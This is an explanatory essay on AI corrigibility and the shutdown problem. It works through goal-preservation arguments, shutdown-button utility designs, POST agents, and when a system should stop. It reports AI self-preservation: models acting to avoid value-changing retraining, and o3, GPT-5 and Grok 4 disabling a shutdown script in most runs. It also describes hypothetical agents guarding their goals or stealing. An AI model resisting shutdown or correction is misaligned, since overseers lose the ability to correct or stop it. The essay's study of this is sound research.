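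Neural networks meet more of these conditions than the museum robot does. Their abilities and values share the same weights, so damage to one may well come with damage to the other, and nobody can write the values down separately and copy them. A developer could train three networks and use the majority output, which would protect against accidental damage to any one of them. But if all three had trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, they would probably all run past a coin placed elsewhere.

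## When should a system's values resist change?

Robust values also preserve mistakes, so people need a way to correct them. Suppose the museum meant to put 50 on line 8 but someone typed 5. Until the staff correct the number, the robot will take the gallery route and break an exhibit every five trips on average, so it has to let them make the correction.

The twelve-line robot can't resist changes to its code, because it chooses only among routes. A more capable agent might also be able to guard its code.

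### Why an agent might guard its goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracted them. One was that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His example, in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess-playing robot whose owner wants it to play checkers too. Suppose the robot plays ten games of chess a day and would play five of each game after the change. The argument is as follows.

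1. The robot picks the action whose predicted results score highest on its utility function.
2. It predicts that after the change it will act on the new function.
3. It would then play five games of chess a day instead of ten.
4. It decides before the change, so it scores this prediction with the old function, which gives five points a day instead of ten.
5. It will therefore resist the change if resisting costs it less than five games a day.

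The fourth step is essential because an agent that scored the future with whatever function it would have by then could adopt one that awards 1,000 points for standing still. The argument doesn't require the goal to be good or the robot to have feelings about it, which is why the argument seems to apply so widely.

Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue similar intermediate goals across a wide range of final goals. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains that he thought keeping its goal would matter more to an AI than surviving. Whether survival is useful depends on the goal. A chess robot has no reason to resist replacement by a faster robot with the same utility function, because the faster robot will play more chess, but it has reason to resist reprogramming.

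### Where the argument can fail

Some exceptions are consistent with this reasoning. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. If the owner will scrap the chess robot unless it learns checkers, playing five games a day is better for it than playing none. Bostrom's exceptions include an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of partners it needs. These agents still judge the change by their old goals, so they have a reason to accept it only as long as the bargain serves those goals.

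The first step is more doubtful, because it assumes that the agent has a single settled goal that leaves out its owner's wishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with protecting itself. Suppose the chess robot also loses eight points for each day it defies its owner. Resisting then earns 10 − 8 = 2 points a day and accepting earns 5, so it accepts. We can't infer that an agent will resist just because resisting would help one of its goals. We also need to know its other goals and how much each one counts.

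Krakovna and Kramar give a formal version of the argument. They assume that training leaves an agent equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training situations. In certain new situations, most of these functions favour staying switched on. Thorstad replies that trained models generalize from similar cases, much as someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it because they have learned about theft in general. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a related theorem by Turner and colleagues because knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do. These are good objections to treating the learned goal as a random draw, but they don't show that the agent will learn the right goal, and the CoinRun agent did not.

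An agent can also be unsure what its goal is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a hindrance to an agent whatever its goal, but concedes that override can help if the agent doesn't regard its goal as settled. The best-known model of this is the off-switch game, in which the agent tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is.

For example, a robot might think that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the owner always recognizes a bad plan and switches the robot off, deferring to the owner is worth 8. If the owner misjudges plans of either kind with probability e, deferring is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is better than going ahead only if e is below one third. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by deferring. *Corrigibility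 Transformation* (2025) adds that the result depends on the agent already trying to maximize a human's utility, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

A system may also have no goal to protect, like the program that follows walls through a maze. Language models are harder to classify, but in some experiments, trained models have acted to avoid retraining that would change their values.

### The trouble with a shutdown button

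A system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down. As Thorstad recounts, Soares and colleagues (2015) set out four requirements. The agent should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

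One might try to do this by adding a term to the utility function that rewards the agent for being shut down. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel and expects to deliver 40 more today. There is a 30% chance the staff will press its shutdown button in the next few minutes. Guarding the button would prevent them from pressing it but take as long as one delivery. The robot receives B points if it is shut down, no matter who does it.

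| Shutdown term B | Leave the button alone (28 + 0.3B) | Guard it (39) | Press it (B) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 39 | 0 | Guard |
| 38 | 39.4 | 39 | 38 | Leave alone |
| 100 | 58 | 39 | 100 | Press |

The robot leaves the button alone only if B is between about 36.7 and 40, and that range shifts during the day as parcels are added or cancelled. Suppose the programmer sets B to 38. If a van arrives with five more parcels, leaving the button alone is worth 42.9 and guarding it is worth 44, so the robot guards it. If five parcels are cancelled instead, leaving it alone is worth 35.9 and pressing it is worth 38, so the robot shuts itself down.

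The programmer could have B recalculated continuously so that it always equals the number of parcels the robot would otherwise deliver. Guarding the button would then waste time, but so would repairing it. If the button's cable came loose, reconnecting it would earn nothing and take time the robot could have spent delivering a parcel, so the robot would fail the requirement about broken safety measures.

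*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a broader limit. The result covers agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards (later rewards count for less) in environments where they can switch themselves off or rewrite their own reward. No single reward function satisfies all five formal versions of Soares and colleagues' criteria across all such environments. This leaves open designs in which the agent's choices don't come from maximizing a single reward function.

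Thorstad questions whether the button examples capture the case people worry about. His dog wants to eat something disgusting and will if left alone, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can likewise change what an agent prefers, because the request is evidence that something is wrong and because the agent may care about respecting requests. The delivery robot has no term for requests, so it can't respond like the dog. Thorstad's reply works for agents that have acquired some concern for what people want, but shutdown matters most when an agent may not have acquired it.

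### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a design for that situation. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, which here means that it would choose between them at random.

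Thornley illustrates the idea with an agent that wants only paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting takes resources that would have made one paperclip, but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

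An agent that maximized its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A POST agent that also meets a few other conditions compares its options separately for each length of time before shutdown, and ignores how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length, so it allows shutdown. The same reasoning applies whenever resisting uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal, which Thornley thinks is nearly always the case.

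The design therefore doesn't need the agent's other values to be right. Teaching an agent to be neutral about length is also much simpler than teaching it to want what people want.

*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the training on two language models with 8 billion weights each. The training encouraged the models to vary their choices by reducing their reward if they repeatedly chose to run for the same length of time before shutdown. Each model was then given 500 new problems in which it could give up some of its score to delay shutdown. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% in Qwen3 and from 42% to 23% in Llama 3.1. The result is promising for choices described in text, but the models were small and far from perfectly neutral. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so would have raised its score whatever the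 length of the run.

The main objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grid mazes, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that always delays gets 4, while a perfectly neutral agent delays half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100. Cullen and colleagues still rate it as fully useful, because they compare the coins it collects with the most it could have collected before the shutdown time it chose. Thorstad argues that agents often should prefer to run longer, since they can use the time to do more good, and that the loss from ignoring this has no upper limit.

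Thornley replies that outside such mazes, nearly every action leaves some chance of the agent running for any given length of time, so the agent wouldn't choose at random and could still make long-term investments. But it would sometimes be reckless. Suppose an agent that wants to enrich its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It has a 99% chance of continuing and earning another $100 if it works honestly, but only a 1% chance if it steals. Honest work therefore brings in $100 on average, and theft brings in $3. The neutral agent still steals, because theft earns more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101).

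Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but notes that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. That is a reasonable answer if someone notices the theft and the first theft does limited damage, but it doesn't cover every way of escaping correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. A reply in the discussion of Cullen and colleagues' work also conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents to work for it, which might not be neutral.

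### How firmly should values be held?

Some researchers think an AI system's values must hold up in every situation, including ones designed to exploit their flaws. They argue that the system's own planner will search for those flaws. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits an error in how the agent scores plans and receives an absurdly high score. A planner that compares four plans has a 0.4% chance of finding such a plan. One that compares 5,000 has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5000), and it will choose that plan whenever it finds it. Written values are fragile in the same way, but here the error could be anywhere in what the agent has learned.

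Others reply that values need only be good enough for the agent to avoid situations that would corrupt them. A recovering gambler doesn't need to resist every casino if he walks home by a street without one. Similarly, an agent that cares about exhibits has no reason to search for plans that merely trick it into judging an exhibit intact, because it can predict that those plans won't protect exhibits. On this view, the planner in the previous paragraph is a poor model of a thoughtful agent, because such an agent also chooses what to think about.

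This seems right about flaws the agent can foresee, but the CoinRun agent had no way to foresee its own, and new surroundings may contain temptations that were absent from training. The gambler's strategy may also lead an agent to avoid retraining, since retraining would change its values too. To prevent this, the agent would have to distinguish correction from corruption, and if its values are wrong, it may draw that line in the wrong place.

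This is the case for keeping values open to correction while nobody can verify them. Let p be the probability that a system's values are right. Suppose that operators who can change them repair wrong values with probability r and spoil right ones with probability e. Openness makes it more likely that the system ends up with the right values if

(1 − p) × r > p × e.

If p is 0.9 and r is 0.5, openness is better as long as e is below about 5.6%. If p rises to 0.99 and r stays the same, e has to be below about 0.5%. So the case for openness weakens as people become more confident in a system's values. It also depends on who the operators are, since e includes the chance that a thief or a corrupt official gets control.

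Openness also makes S harder to measure, because whether a successful repair counts as a failure depends on which aim we take as the original.

A very capable agent might not stay open to correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility paradoxical in such an agent, because the agent would have to accept constraints it could overcome. If it accepts them because it values doing so, someone must first have given it that value, so the original problem of instilling values remains. Technical barriers are an alternative, but nobody has shown that they work against such a capable system. The agent might also conclude for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

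The goal-preservation argument could even support corrigibility, because an agent that values being correctable has a reason to protect that value along with its others. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal of this kind by Christiano, in which training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown would plausibly make corrigibility stable. But this training could teach the agent to defer only in cases like those it was trained on.

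Developers have adopted mixtures of these positions. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development, generally above its broader ethical judgement. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give a model mistaken values without its knowing. Claude may still disagree openly and refuse requests it finds wrong, but it should not resist correction through deception or sabotage. The constitution also includes a few prohibitions that are meant to hold regardless of any argument against them. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. These documents state what the companies intend, not how well training achieves it.

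### When should a system stop?

Even a correctable system can do harm before anyone corrects it, so its designers may want it to stop by itself when it meets something unfamiliar. How much useful work this loses depends largely on false alarms. Suppose a museum uses a delivery robot, and 1% of its trips involve a danger it doesn't understand. A detector stops the robot on 90% of those trips and on 5% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 trips, it stops on 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so the museum loses 5.5 ordinary deliveries for every dangerous trip it prevents. That is worthwhile if the danger is to a Ming vase, but not if it is to something easily replaced.

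Stopping must also be safe. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites work by Carey and Everitt, who would require a system to keep people informed enough to ask for shutdown when it would help, and to make sure that shutting down does no harm. A robot that cuts its own power while carrying a vase fails the second requirement. It should put the vase down first, so it must still be competent while it is stopping. A system designed to stop safely therefore needs some robustness in function too.

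People could instead deny a system the means to resist being stopped. *The shutdown problem* argues that this is difficult and makes an agent less useful, because web browsing, robot limbs and an understanding of the wider world can help an agent do its work as well as resist. For example, a museum robot that can't leave its corridor is easy to switch off, but it can't fetch parcels from the loading bay.

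Interrupting a system that is still learning can also distort what it learns. If staff often switch off a robot in the east corridor, it delivers fewer parcels on those trips and may learn to avoid the corridor. *The Veto Variable* reports that Orseau and Armstrong showed how to prevent such distortions for some learning algorithms, though their guarantee concerns what the system learns in the long run.

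Finally, the system has to understand that it should stop. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept the script from stopping them in 88–95% of runs. With an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Much of it therefore seems to have arisen because the models were told both to finish the problems and to let the script run, but not which instruction took priority.
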